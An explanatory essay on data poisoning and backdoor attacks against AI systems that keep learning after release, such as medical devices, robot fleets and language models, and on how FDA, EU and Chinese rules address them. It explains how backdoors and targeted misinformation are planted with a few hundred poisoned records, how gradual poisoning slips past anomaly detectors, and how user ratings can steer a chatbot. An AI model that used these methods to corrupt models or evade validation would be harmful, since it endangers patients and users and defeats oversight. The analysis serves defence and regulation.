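# Cybersecurity regulation and poisoning attacks on AI that keeps learning

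## What it means for AI to keep learning, and what security rules assume

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters an AI system's training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. The model might miss a disease in certain patients, or send a robot arm the wrong way when a particular object is on the table. The attacker doesn't need to break into the product's software. Cybersecurity rules for products developed mostly in response to attacks that exploit mistakes in program code, and it is unclear how well they handle poisoning. The problem gets harder when a product keeps learning after sale, because it keeps taking in new training data that an attacker could poison.

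Few medical products keep learning in use yet. Roughly 1,500 AI-enabled devices have US authorisation. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for governing devices that change, notes that marketed devices are generally locked, meaning the model stays the same until the manufacturer releases a new version. China's regulator does not allow a device to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. Large language models are also largely static, because learning new tasks tends to erode a model's skill at old ones, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026). Part of the danger is therefore still in the future. But a manufacturer can gather data from a locked product in the field, train a new version on it and ship that version as an update, and poisoned records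 can get into the model this way.

### Training, parameters and test data

A machine-learning model is, roughly, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training sets these numbers. In the most common method, a program gives the model an example, compares the model's answer with the correct answer attached to the example (the label), adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. A model that recognises tumours does so using parameters learned from data, not a rule that someone wrote.

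Developers hold back some data to test whether training worked. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines test data in its public glossary of AI terms as data "never shown to the algorithm during training". A good score on this data is evidence about cases that resemble the test set. It is much weaker evidence about kinds of cases missing from the test set, and attackers can exploit this limit.

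### Three ways of updating a model

The FDA glossary defines a locked model as one that gives the same output each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. A locked program that reads chest X-rays will judge a given image the same way on its first day in a hospital and three years later. The robotic equivalent is a control policy (the model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements) trained once on recorded demonstrations and then installed as it is. In *Learning While Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) start with such a policy and argue that it is not good enough for real use, because robots in homes and shops keep encountering objects and failures that the demonstrations did not cover.

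Periodic retraining keeps the model locked between versions. The product gathers data in use, and the manufacturer trains a new version on the larger dataset, tests it and releases it. *Cardiovascular Sciences Research Consortium Think Tank* recommends roughly this for AI in heart monitoring, with the model frozen until the next planned iteration while a dataset is built up. Afdideh and colleagues applied periodic retraining to a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They started with 8,134 training records, added a batch of hospital data in each of five rounds until they had 16,268, and retrained the model every time. They tested each new version on the same set of 4,067 patients. In robotics, Wang and colleagues describe earlier work that follows a "collect-train-deploy" cycle, and they object that it adapts too slowly when conditions change.

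A continuously learning system changes its parameters during use. One medical example is the iLet, insulin-dosing software from Beta Bionics for people with type 1 diabetes, which FDA (2023) cleared for sale after a trial with 440 participants. The software starts with only the user's body weight. Every five minutes it reads a glucose sensor and calculates a dose, and its controllers "continually adapt" to that person's needs. It is arguable whether this adaptive control counts as machine learning, but the label hardly matters for security, because Monday's readings affect what the device does on Friday. Hard limits cap the background insulin rate at 11.5 units an hour and each automatic correction in response to the sensor at 3 units, and what the software learns from one patient is not applied to others.

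Wang and colleagues had sixteen two-armed robots work at eight tasks, ranging from restocking groceries to brewing tea. The robots sent their experience to a central learner, which updated a single shared policy and sent it back to all of them as they worked. Average success reached 95%, and the procedure typically needed only a few hours of real-world operation. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) does something similar with training fleets of up to 96 robots. These are research systems, but in them data from one machine changes what every other machine does, which the insulin software avoids by design.

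The line between periodic and continuous learning is not sharp. The robots received refreshed copies of the policy at intervals, so each copy was briefly a fixed model. FDA's glossary entry for "continual machine learning" describes changes that typically go through a well-defined validation process, a description that would cover much periodic retraining. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* separates near-real-time updating of parameters from batch retraining under controlled release, because the frequency and scope of change affect how feasible oversight is. That seems the right place to draw the line, since the important differences are how long new data takes to alter behaviour and whether anyone tests the result before it reaches a patient or a shop floor.

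### The learning loop

Any product that learns from its own use, quickly or slowly, goes round the same circle. Different people can interfere at each point.

1. The product collects data in use. For a sepsis predictor these are vital signs and laboratory results; for a robot fleet they are recordings of attempts, including the failures and the moments when a person stepped in. Patients, nurses, equipment suppliers and connected record systems can all affect a hospital's data. Anyone who shares a room with a robot can affect what it records. An outsider can often reach this stage with no break-in at all.

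2. Someone selects and labels the data. Clinicians, the manufacturer's staff or outside contractors decide which records to keep and what the right answer was. Software can do some of this as well: *Learning from Fleet Experience* cites earlier robot work in which a program judged success itself, so that the fleet could practise with limited human supervision. A person who can fool that judge can write labels.

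3. The manufacturer trains the model, usually on a mixture of old and new data. Its engineers have access here, and so do the cloud company that runs the computers, the suppliers of any pretrained component and the authors of open-source code. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), include even the random number generator among the pieces an attacker might change. In federated learning, where many sites train one shared model without pooling their raw data, each hospital computes its own update and sends it in, so each hospital has a hand in this stage too.

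4. The manufacturer tests the new version. Its own staff control the test set, but the records in that set came from somewhere, and if they came from the same hospitals as the training data, the same person may have touched both.

5. The manufacturer releases the update. Whoever controls the update server or the signing keys can tamper with the model here. This is the familiar territory of software security.

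6. The new version goes to work and produces new data. A sepsis alarm that prompts early treatment will change which patients later appear in the records as septic. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls this a feedback loop: the model's outputs shape the data it later receives. It needs no attacker, but it can carry an attacker's influence into the next round.

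A manufacturer would hope to stop a bad batch at the fourth stage, and sometimes it will. In the last round of the sepsis experiment, Afdideh and colleagues fed in 25,000 records with corrupted measurements and labels. The retrained model's sensitivity, the share of septic patients it catches, fell to 0.428. This was below the floor of 0.65 that they had set, so their system rejected the model. But another standard score, the area under the ROC curve, only fell from 0.922 for the original model to 0.912. This score measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, and a team that watched only this number could have released the retrained model. The corruption was also crude, and the experimenters had designed it to trigger a rejection.

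### Poisoning and evasion

Poisoning attacks tamper with a model's training, while evasion attacks alter the input at the moment of use so that an unchanged model errs. The usual example of evasion is a stop sign with a few marks on it that a car's vision system reads as a speed limit sign. An evasion attacker has to alter every input that is meant to go wrong, whereas a poisoner tampers in advance and every copy of the poisoned model carries the error. A backdoor attack combines the two, because the model learns a behaviour in training that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Vassilev and colleagues describe it as the only attack in the literature that needs control over both training data and inputs at use.

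Their catalogue sorts attacks by whether they occur in the training stage or the deployment stage, which works well for a locked model but less well for a product that keeps learning. If someone shows a robot a doctored image on Tuesday and the robot uploads its recordings that night, the image is an input on Tuesday and training data on Wednesday. The same act can therefore be an evasion attack first and a poisoning attack later. A company that defends its inputs and its training data with separate teams and tools may find that neither team considers this attack its responsibility.

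Vassilev and colleagues use "model poisoning" for any attack in which the adversary controls the model or its parameters. They say it is most common in federated learning, where a participant sends in a malicious update, and in supply chains. The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, defines the term more narrowly. In the European Commission's *Article 15* page, which reproduces the Act's cybersecurity article, it means manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training". A hospital that submits a rigged update to a shared model is therefore committing model poisoning in the researchers' sense but not under the Act's definition, though other words in the same article may still cover it. From here on, the term has its wider meaning except in discussion of the Act's text.

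### Law, guidance and standards

Documents that mention these attacks differ greatly in legal force. Statutes and EU regulations are binding. For instance, Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for finding and addressing security vulnerabilities after sale. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation and AI Act are also binding, and a maker of an AI device may have to satisfy both.

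Agency guidance states how a regulator thinks a manufacturer could meet the law, but it is not binding. For example, a statute that Congress passed in 2022 lets FDA approve plans under which a manufacturer can make listed changes without a new application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) advises manufacturers on what to put in these plans and has "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" printed at the top. In practice, guidance still carries weight because a company that ignores it has to convince the same agency that it meets the law.

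Technical standards and reference documents are voluntary unless a law gives them some effect, so a document can name data poisoning and define it well without obliging anyone to act on it. The NIST catalogue states that it lacks the force of law, and it was meant partly as raw material for later standards. Harmonised standards in Europe are also voluntary, but a manufacturer that follows one is legally presumed to have met the requirement it covers. FDA's glossary, which defines a locked model, ranks below all of these and states that it is not even guidance.

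### The assumption to be tested

Critics say security regulation assumes that a product has a fixed state, which somebody examined and approved, and that a security flaw is a defect an expert can locate in that product and patch.

There is good evidence that medical device rules assume a product will stay largely the same after approval. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for Congress, explains that FDA judges a device at one moment and assumes it will change little once in use. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* finds that the EU's device regulation suits products that are static at certification and has no explicit provision for approving or monitoring algorithms that change themselves.

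The second half is more of an inference, based on the kind of proof regulators ask for. According to FDA's published summary for the insulin software, the company analysed its cybersecurity risks and supplied a software bill of materials (a list of the program's components) and penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break in. The bill of materials and the testing are sensible ways to look for weaknesses in code and connections, but they aren't designed to show what an adaptive algorithm might learn from false glucose readings. The dose limits, which are a safety feature, probably protect more against that.

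Lawmakers have noticed some of this. The AI Act names data poisoning and has a clause on systems that "continue to learn" after sale. American law allows for planned changes. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. According to the law firm Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* (2026), the paper acknowledges that such devices might keep adjusting after deployment. It is unclear whether these provisions would catch a poisoned model or only mention the problem.

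Under China's rules, a check could miss a backdoor even when the model is locked. When a manufacturer retrains a device on new data, the change counts as major only if performance on test cases differs by a statistically significant amount from the last registered version. Otherwise, the manufacturer handles the update internally and makes no new submission. A backdoor activated only by a trigger absent from the test cases could leave the score about the same, and the update would go through as minor. There might also be no faulty line of code to find afterwards.

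## How poisoned training data changes a model

In a poisoning attack, the attacker supplies some of the records used to train a model. The manufacturer's training program still works as designed, searching for parameters that fit the records it receives.

### Training as a problem inside a problem

Researchers usually write poisoning as two problems, one nested in the other. The inner problem is ordinary training, which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, describe as a search for the parameters with the smallest total loss. With the attacker's records included, it becomes:

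θ(P) = the θ that minimises the sum of ℓ(f(x; θ), y) over every record (x, y) in D and P

Here x is an input, such as a chest X-ray, and y is its label. A model with parameters θ gives the answer f(x; θ), and the loss ℓ measures how far that answer is from the label. D stands for the clean training records and P for the poisoned ones. The trained parameters, θ(P), depend on P, which is what gives the attacker a way in. The outer problem belongs to the attacker:

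chosen P = the P in B that maximises A(θ(P))

A measures how well the trained model serves the attacker's goal. B is the set of poisoned datasets the attacker could realistically slip in, such as those with at most 250 records, each with a believable label. The manufacturer solves the inner problem without knowing P is there.

An exact solution takes a lot of computation, because scoring even one candidate P means training a model on it. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio and colleagues found a shortcut for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. They calculated which way to move a poisoned record to raise the error on held-out data. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey, reports that a single such record raised the error on handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%, although the method requires full knowledge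 of the algorithm and its training data. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), by the same group as the 2012 paper, notes that these attacks can also target classifiers retrained on data from use. Many backdoor attacks don't need this calculation. The attacker puts a mark on some images and changes their labels, and the model learns to associate the mark with the new label.

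### Three goals an attacker might have

The simplest goal is general degradation, where A is the model's average error on ordinary cases. In *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning*, researchers corrupted the data of some participants in a shared model that classifies heart signals. With the largest number of malicious participants, accuracy fell from 88.87% to 33.87%. Any routine accuracy test would reveal a drop this large.

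An attacker may instead want errors on chosen cases, such as one patient, one group or one medical fact. A then counts only those errors, and the model's other answers should stay correct. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) tested one such method, called feature collision, in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* The attacker alters some training images, without changing their labels, until the network's internal description of them nearly matches that of the target image. The trained model then tends to put the target in the same class as the altered images. The attack worked 92% of the time under conditions close to the original experiment, but only 7% of the time when the target image was flipped left to right, which is a smaller change than the difference between two scans of a real patient.

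Attackers may find it easier to plant specific errors in language models. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted false biomedical facts by editing 1.1% of a model's weights, and the model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. Editing weights directly is model poisoning rather than data poisoning, but the result shows that a model can contain a few false facts and still score normally on other tasks.

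With a backdoor, A is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's answer. Gu and colleagues add the condition that the model must pass a customer's acceptance test, which requires its accuracy on held-out data to reach some threshold. Their attacker looks for parameters that reach this threshold and also make the model misbehave on the trigger, so a successful attack passes the test by definition.

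### Moving a cutoff with five records

Suppose a blood test gives one number per patient. Healthy patients average 10 and diseased patients average 20, with 100 records of each. A classifier has a single parameter, a cutoff midway between the two averages, so it labels anyone above 15 as diseased.

An attacker adds five false records with readings of 70 and labels them healthy. The healthy average becomes (100 × 10 + 5 × 70) / 105 = 12.86, and the cutoff moves to (12.86 + 20) / 2 = 16.43. The classifier now misses diseased patients with readings between 15 and 16.43. All 200 original records are still correct, and the midpoint rule has not changed. A test on clean data would show the damage only if it included enough diseased patients in that narrow range.

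A reading of 70 would stand out to anyone who plotted the data. An attacker who sticks to believable readings of 20 needs 40 false records to move the cutoff by the same amount. More clean data also helps the defender. With 1,000 records in each group, five readings of 70 move the cutoff only to 15.15, and the attacker would need fifty of them to reach 16.43. For a given false reading, the shift in this classifier depends on the share of records that are poisoned, because every record in a group counts equally toward its average.

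### Why a clean test misses a backdoor

A small change to the example makes a backdoor possible. Each record now has a second number, t, which is 1 if the patient's file carries some unusual mark and 0 otherwise. The classifier compares the score, reading + w × t, with 15. Training also sets the new parameter w.

No clean record has the mark, so w × t is zero for every clean record, whatever w is. Clean tests therefore cannot distinguish a classifier with w = 0 from one with w = −10. But with w = −10, a diseased patient whose reading is 20 and whose file has the mark gets a score of 10, and the classifier calls that patient healthy. The attacker can produce this value of w by supplying marked records with high readings and "healthy" labels. Adding more clean records does little to correct w, because they contain no information about it.

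In real networks, the same parameters handle both the trigger and the ordinary features of an image, but these networks can still come close to this ideal. Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a digit classifier, using one bright pixel as the trigger, and its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Their backdoored traffic-sign model classified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs stayed close to that of an unpoisoned model.

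Experimenters get around the problem by measuring the backdoor with a second test set. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), for example, the researchers ran the usual clean test and then tested the model on images stamped with a small white square. They could do this because they had chosen the trigger themselves. A hospital or regulator would have to guess the trigger, which could be a mark, a phrase, a scanner setting or a combination of ordinary features.

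### How many poisoned records an attack takes

The best evidence on how many poisoned samples an attack needs comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They gave most of the larger ones proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, as developers commonly do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document had a snippet of normal text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

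The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text. The result looks much more like the example with the mark than the one with the cutoff.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They taught a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack, which depended far more on the number of poisoned examples. Fine-tuning is probably the closer comparison for a medical product, since a manufacturer is more likely to adapt an existing model than to train one on the whole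 web.

The team showed that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a research model, but this doesn't establish that 250 would be enough to compromise a finished product. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and teaching a model to make a subtle clinical error might take more examples. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German. The team also didn't test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the safety training that commercial models go through afterwards.

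### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can make an attack work better. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a language model to answer only in German and then had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only properly formatted lists, so the data contained no German. A second copy of the original model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Without the clean lists, using twenty times as many lists written for Michael produced German in at most 4% of answers.

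The explanation they suggest is about contrast. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the name always appear together, so training can attach the German habit to either one. It tends to pick the task, which is the larger feature, and nothing shows up in ordinary conversation. Clean lists rule out the task as the cause, which leaves the name. They put this into a formula for the strength of the backdoor:

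L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + qN))

L is the fraction of the unwanted trait that appears when the trigger is present. The number of poisoned examples is n, the number of clean ones is N, and q is the similarity between the clean and poisoned tasks, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists tying the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with n = 5,000, L is about 0.03 with no clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. As N grows further, L approaches 1/(1 + c/n), which depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. This fits what Souly and colleagues found. However, Clarke and colleagues treat the formula as a simplified hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why one of their models learned the habit from a very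 large amount of poisoned data alone.

Traits pass through unrelated data, as in the German experiment, only when both models start from the same parameters. The researchers' test on handwritten digits is more relevant to imaging. They took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, put a white patch on each and labelled them all 7. After training on these and some correctly labelled images of other digits, the model classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%. The patch almost always worked on 0 to 4, with or without the clean images, so the clean data spread an existing backdoor to digits the attacker had never poisoned.

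If a manufacturer that retrains at intervals trains a trial model on a suspicious batch alone, the model might behave well, but the same batch could produce a backdoor once it is merged with years of similar clean records. The experiments used small models and purpose-built poison, so it is too early to say how often this would happen in practice. Clean data can also protect a model. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which poison making up less than about 5% of the human feedback used to train a chatbot did not produce a backdoor that worked on all requests.

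### Medical text

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues simulated a poisoning attack on the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, by inserting AI-written medical articles containing false information. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where Eric Oermann's team did the work, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. The standard open-source benchmarks for medical language models did not detect the poisoned models.

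The models gave bad advice on topics the attackers had chosen, so this is a case of chosen errors, with no trigger in the usual sense. The benchmarks evidently didn't cover those topics closely enough. A test with the right questions could have caught the bad advice. Detection is therefore more promising than with a backdoor, where the tester needs the trigger as well as the question.

The team showed that an attacker could hide fake articles in the invisible code of a web page and wait for them to end up in a training dataset, without needing access to a hospital or a developer. One of their examples was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

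Attackers can also poison fine-tuning data. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* reports that models gave harmful advice more often as the poisoned share of their fine-tuning data rose, while their scores on medical benchmarks stayed level.

### Medical images

Backdoors work on medical images under laboratory conditions, but their success depends heavily on the dataset and the training method. *Secure yet fragile*, a study of models trained across several sites, reports attack success of up to 99.93% on images of bowel tissue and 100% on images of kidney cells under the most common method of combining the sites' updates. Under another method, the attack had a success rate of zero on abdominal scans, but models remained highly vulnerable on the kidney images.

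The number of poisoned images an attacker needs is much harder to state, because most experiments report a percentage. *BAPLe++* (2026) covers six collections of X-rays and tissue slides and poisons 5% of the training images in each. It trains on only 32 images per class, so with two classes 5% would be about three images. Testing a single fixed rate can't show whether the attack's effect depends on the number of poisoned images or on their percentage.

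The percentage of a dataset that is poisoned can also mislead readers about how concentrated the poison is. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) shows that if an attacker relabels images as a class that originally made up a share q of the dataset, and the poison amounts to a share p, the poisoned fraction of that class is p/(q + p). With ten equal classes and 10% poisoning, half of the images in the target class are poisoned. If the target class started with half the dataset, the same 10% would poison only a sixth of it.

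Schwarzschild and colleagues had already objected in 2020 to measuring poisoning as a percentage of the dataset. When they held the poisoned share at 1% and changed the size of the dataset, success rates showed no consistent trend. They also came close to testing a fixed count when they trained an image classifier from scratch with 250 poisoned images. The attack succeeded between 0% and 44% of the time, depending on the method. However, each poisoned image had to look almost unchanged and keep its correct label. An attacker without these limits, such as a hospital employee who could both mark a scan and change its diagnosis, would have an easier job.

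Work on other biological data gives some reason to doubt that 250 poisoned documents are always enough to install a backdoor. In *Poisoning the Genome*, researchers poisoned two models that generate DNA sequences, increasing the dose as training went on. They detected no backdoor until poison reached about 0.35% of the data seen so far. By about 1%, most of the triggers they could install worked almost every time. A dose of 0.35% is a hundred times the largest share that 250 documents made up in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the DNA experiments weren't designed to separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the data.

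### The hospital with a million images

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 security studies in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* and concluded that attackers with 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health care AI whatever the size of the dataset, typically with a success rate of 60% or more. In their opening example, an insider slips about 250 poisoned images into a radiology system's training set of a million, and the system misses early lung cancers in certain groups of patients for years before anyone notices.

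The example is hypothetical. Abtahi and colleagues carried out no attacks, and they describe their eight scenarios as projections. Their estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months is expert judgement. Their reasoning about who has access is still persuasive. Radiology technicians, laboratory staff and research coordinators add records as part of their normal work, and a few hundred images added over several months would not look strange.

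The imaging figures have weaker support. For the kind of network most common in radiology, their summary of the evidence gives 100 to 500 poisoned images, success rates of 70% to 95% and datasets of 10,000 to a million images. They cite the later journal version of *BadNets*. The 2017 paper contains no medical images. Gu and colleagues tested handwritten digits and traffic signs, and reported that the attack on digits still succeeded when backdoored images were only 10% of the training set, or about 6,000 of 60,000 images. Their traffic sign dataset had only 8,612 images in total.

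Abtahi and colleagues also propose that repetition makes the poison effective. Training usually passes over the data three to five times, so 250 poisoned samples give the model 750 to 1,250 exposures, which they consider enough however much clean data there is. But the clean records are repeated just as often, so repetition alone can't explain why adding clean data doesn't dilute the poison. The better explanation is that clean records contain almost no information about the trigger, as in the example with the mark. That explanation should apply to images as well as text, and the digit experiment by Clarke and colleagues gives it some support.

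A few hundred images with an obvious trigger and false labels could plausibly plant a backdoor in a large imaging model, but the experiments described here don't establish this. To test it, someone would need to train a model on 250 marked X-rays alongside 10,000, then 100,000, then a million clean ones, and see whether the backdoor survives.

For many medical products, it might matter little whether an attack depends on the number of poisoned records or on their share of the dataset, because the datasets are small. The sepsis predictor that Afdideh and colleagues retrained started with 8,134 records, and 5% of that is about 400. Either way, an attacker may need no more than a few hundred records to poison a dataset of this size.

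## How learning after release extends the attack

In the attacks described so far, the attacker prepares poisoned records before the manufacturer trains a model on them. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) calls this static poisoning. In dynamic poisoning, the attacker watches the learner and chooses new poisoned data as training goes on. In the two-level formula, this means the attacker no longer has to pick all of P in advance.

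The attacker also needs no access to the developer's computers. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) studied SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from the mail its users receive. Anyone can add to its training data by sending an email. Nelson's attack messages contained long lists of ordinary words, so that the filter would treat those words as signs of spam and block legitimate mail. About 100 of these messages, added to 10,000 normal ones, made the filter unusable.

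An attacker who fails can try again with something different. With periodic retraining, the attacker gets one attempt per release, and the manufacturer can test the result before shipping it, whereas continuous learning may allow thousands of attempts with no test in between. How much the attacker can learn from each attempt depends on how easily they can observe the product's behavior. Anyone in a shop can see what its robot does, but a hospital's sepsis alarms are mostly seen by staff.

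### A heart monitor with a moving baseline

Suppose a bedside monitor keeps a baseline T for a patient's resting heart rate, and sounds an alarm when a reading is 20 beats per minute above it. Resting heart rate changes as a patient recovers, so the monitor adjusts the baseline after each reading x:

new T = T + a(x − T)

The constant a sets the speed of learning. With a = 0.01, each reading moves the baseline T one hundredth of the way toward that reading. As a safeguard, the monitor learns only from readings within d = 5 beats of T. T starts at the patient's true resting rate of 70.

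An attacker who controls the sensor gains nothing by sending a reading of 90, because the monitor won't learn from it. The most useful false reading is T + 5, the highest the monitor accepts, which raises the baseline by 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. The next false reading can then be slightly higher. After 200 readings the baseline is 80, and the alarm sounds at 100 instead of 90. The last false reading is just under 85, which the monitor would have rejected at the start. Each step is only 0.05 beats, so a test that compares each version only with the previous one would find almost nothing.

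The attacker may not control every reading. Suppose they supply a share p, and the honest readings all sit at 70. If D is the distance of T above 70, each reading changes D on average by:

a[pd − (1 − p)D]

The attacker's push, pd, stays constant, while the pull from honest readings grows as the baseline moves away from them. The two balance when the baseline is D = pd/(1 − p) too high. However long the attack lasts, the baseline settles 0.56 beats too high for p = 0.1 and 3.33 beats too high for p = 0.4.

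But this limit holds only while the monitor still accepts honest readings. With p = 0.6 the formula gives 7.5, but the baseline never settles there. After about 270 readings it is 5 beats too high, and honest readings of 70 fall outside the window. The safeguard then rejects them, so nothing pulls the baseline back, and it climbs by an average of 0.03 per reading for as long as the attacker continues.

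When honest readings are all identical, the attacker needs more than half the stream to do this. Real heart rates vary, which makes the attack easier. If half the honest readings are 67 and half are 73, the monitor starts rejecting the 67s once the baseline T passes 72. Those readings were pulling the baseline back the most. An attacker with p = 0.4, who could otherwise shift the baseline by only 3.33 beats, can now push it past 78, where the monitor rejects the 73s as well. With these readings, any share above one third is enough. An attacker with a tenth of the readings can still shift the baseline by only 0.56 beats.

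### What forgetting does to the attacker's cost

The heart monitor is a simple case of a detector that security researchers have studied for two decades. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) traces the first analysis to Nelson in 2005 and to Nelson and Joseph in 2006, and says the question came up in designing systems to catch viruses and network intrusions. The detector averages the normal data it has collected, draws a sphere of fixed radius around that average, and flags anything outside. The attacker wants it to accept a malicious item outside the sphere. The best strategy, as with the heart monitor, is to keep adding points at the edge of the sphere in the direction of that item.

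Nelson and Joseph assumed that the detector remembers every point it has accepted. Each new point then counts for less than the one before, so the attack keeps slowing down. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, give the resulting bound:

i ≥ n(e^D − 1)

Here i is the number of attack points, n is the number of points the detector started with, and D is the distance moved, measured in radii. The number of attack points needed rises exponentially with distance. Kloft and Laskov then analysed detectors that hold a fixed n points and drop an old one whenever a new one arrives. For these, D = i/n, so the number needed rises only in proportion to the distance.

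The heart monitor's radius is 5 beats, and a = 0.01 corresponds to a memory of 100 readings. An attacker with full control needs 200 readings to move the monitor's baseline 10 beats and 500 to move it 25 beats. If the monitor started with 100 readings and never forgot any, the 10-beat shift would take about 640 readings and the 25-beat shift almost 15,000.

Which old point the detector drops matters surprisingly little. Kloft and Laskov found that the attacker's effort grew in proportion to how far the detector was moved, whether the detector removed the oldest point, a random one, or a point's worth of the current average. They expected better protection from removing the old point most similar to the new one, since this keeps the stored data varied. In simulations the attack still advanced steadily, and on data with many dimensions it advanced faster than against the averaging rule.

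A designer can't solve this by making the baseline retain all past readings equally, because it would then stop tracking changes in the patient. A longer memory is a compromise. With a = 0.001, the attacker needs 2,000 readings to move the baseline 10 beats, but the monitor also takes ten times as long to adjust to a real change.

Some systems reset the model when they detect drift, which is a change in the incoming data or in the model's accuracy. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of learners that protect networks of connected devices, warns that poisoned data may set off false drift alarms and cause premature resets. A reset could also erase the long memory that made the attack difficult. However, an attacker can't assume that data made to fool the model will also fool the drift detector. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot,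 2026) found that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against the drift detectors that accompany them.

### How much of the data an attacker needs

Kloft and Laskov also derived the limit for an attacker who supplies only a share p of the data. Measured in radii, it is p/(1 − p), the same as in the heart monitor. They tested this formula on real web requests and 20 types of web server attack. An adversary would have needed to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the type of attack, to get the detector to accept it. For one type, the formula predicted 15.2%, and a simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

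They point out that buying this much traffic on a busy website would be very expensive. A medical device that learns from one patient has no crowd of honest users, so whoever controls its only sensor supplies all the data. Learning from each patient separately, as the iLet insulin software does, stops a poisoned setting from spreading to other patients, but it also means that no other patient's readings dilute the false ones. Fixed limits on what the device can do therefore matter more.

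Kloft and Laskov's safeguard tracks how often the detector rejects honest data. If the rate passes a set limit, the system returns to an earlier safe state and pauses learning. This prevents the runaway in the heart monitor, because the runaway depends on the detector rejecting honest readings. With a limit of 0.5%, an attacker who supplies a tenth of the readings could move the baseline at most 0.58 beats, barely more than the 0.56 calculated earlier. The rate is difficult to measure because someone has to know which readings are honest. In the experiment, the researchers had set aside clean requests for this. A hospital might need a second sensor or regular manual checks.

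The window's width should probably stay fixed. In the 2012 journal version of the paper, Kloft and Laskov note that a radius that updates itself would give attackers another target. A monitor that widened its window after a run of unusual readings would let the attacker take bigger steps.

Nelson tested a gradual poisoning attack, which Nelson called "Boiling Frog", on a detector that looks for unusual traffic in a computer network. The attacker adds junk traffic and increases the amount each week by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15%. At 5% and 15%, the detector missed far more attacks within a few weeks. The slower schedules took many weeks to do the same damage but were harder to notice. A medical device may stay in use for years, which could give an attacker enough time to use a slower schedule.

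### Learning from users' reactions

The heart monitor has a small feedback loop, because its current baseline determines which readings it learns from next. Chatbots have a more obvious one when developers train them on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user who can only rate a model's answers can still push it toward a false one. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and say on heads that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle, and on tails that no such species exists. The attacker then upvotes the false answer whenever it comes up. The coin matters because this kind of training changes a model most when it could give either of two answers, and has little effect on an answer it already gives every time.

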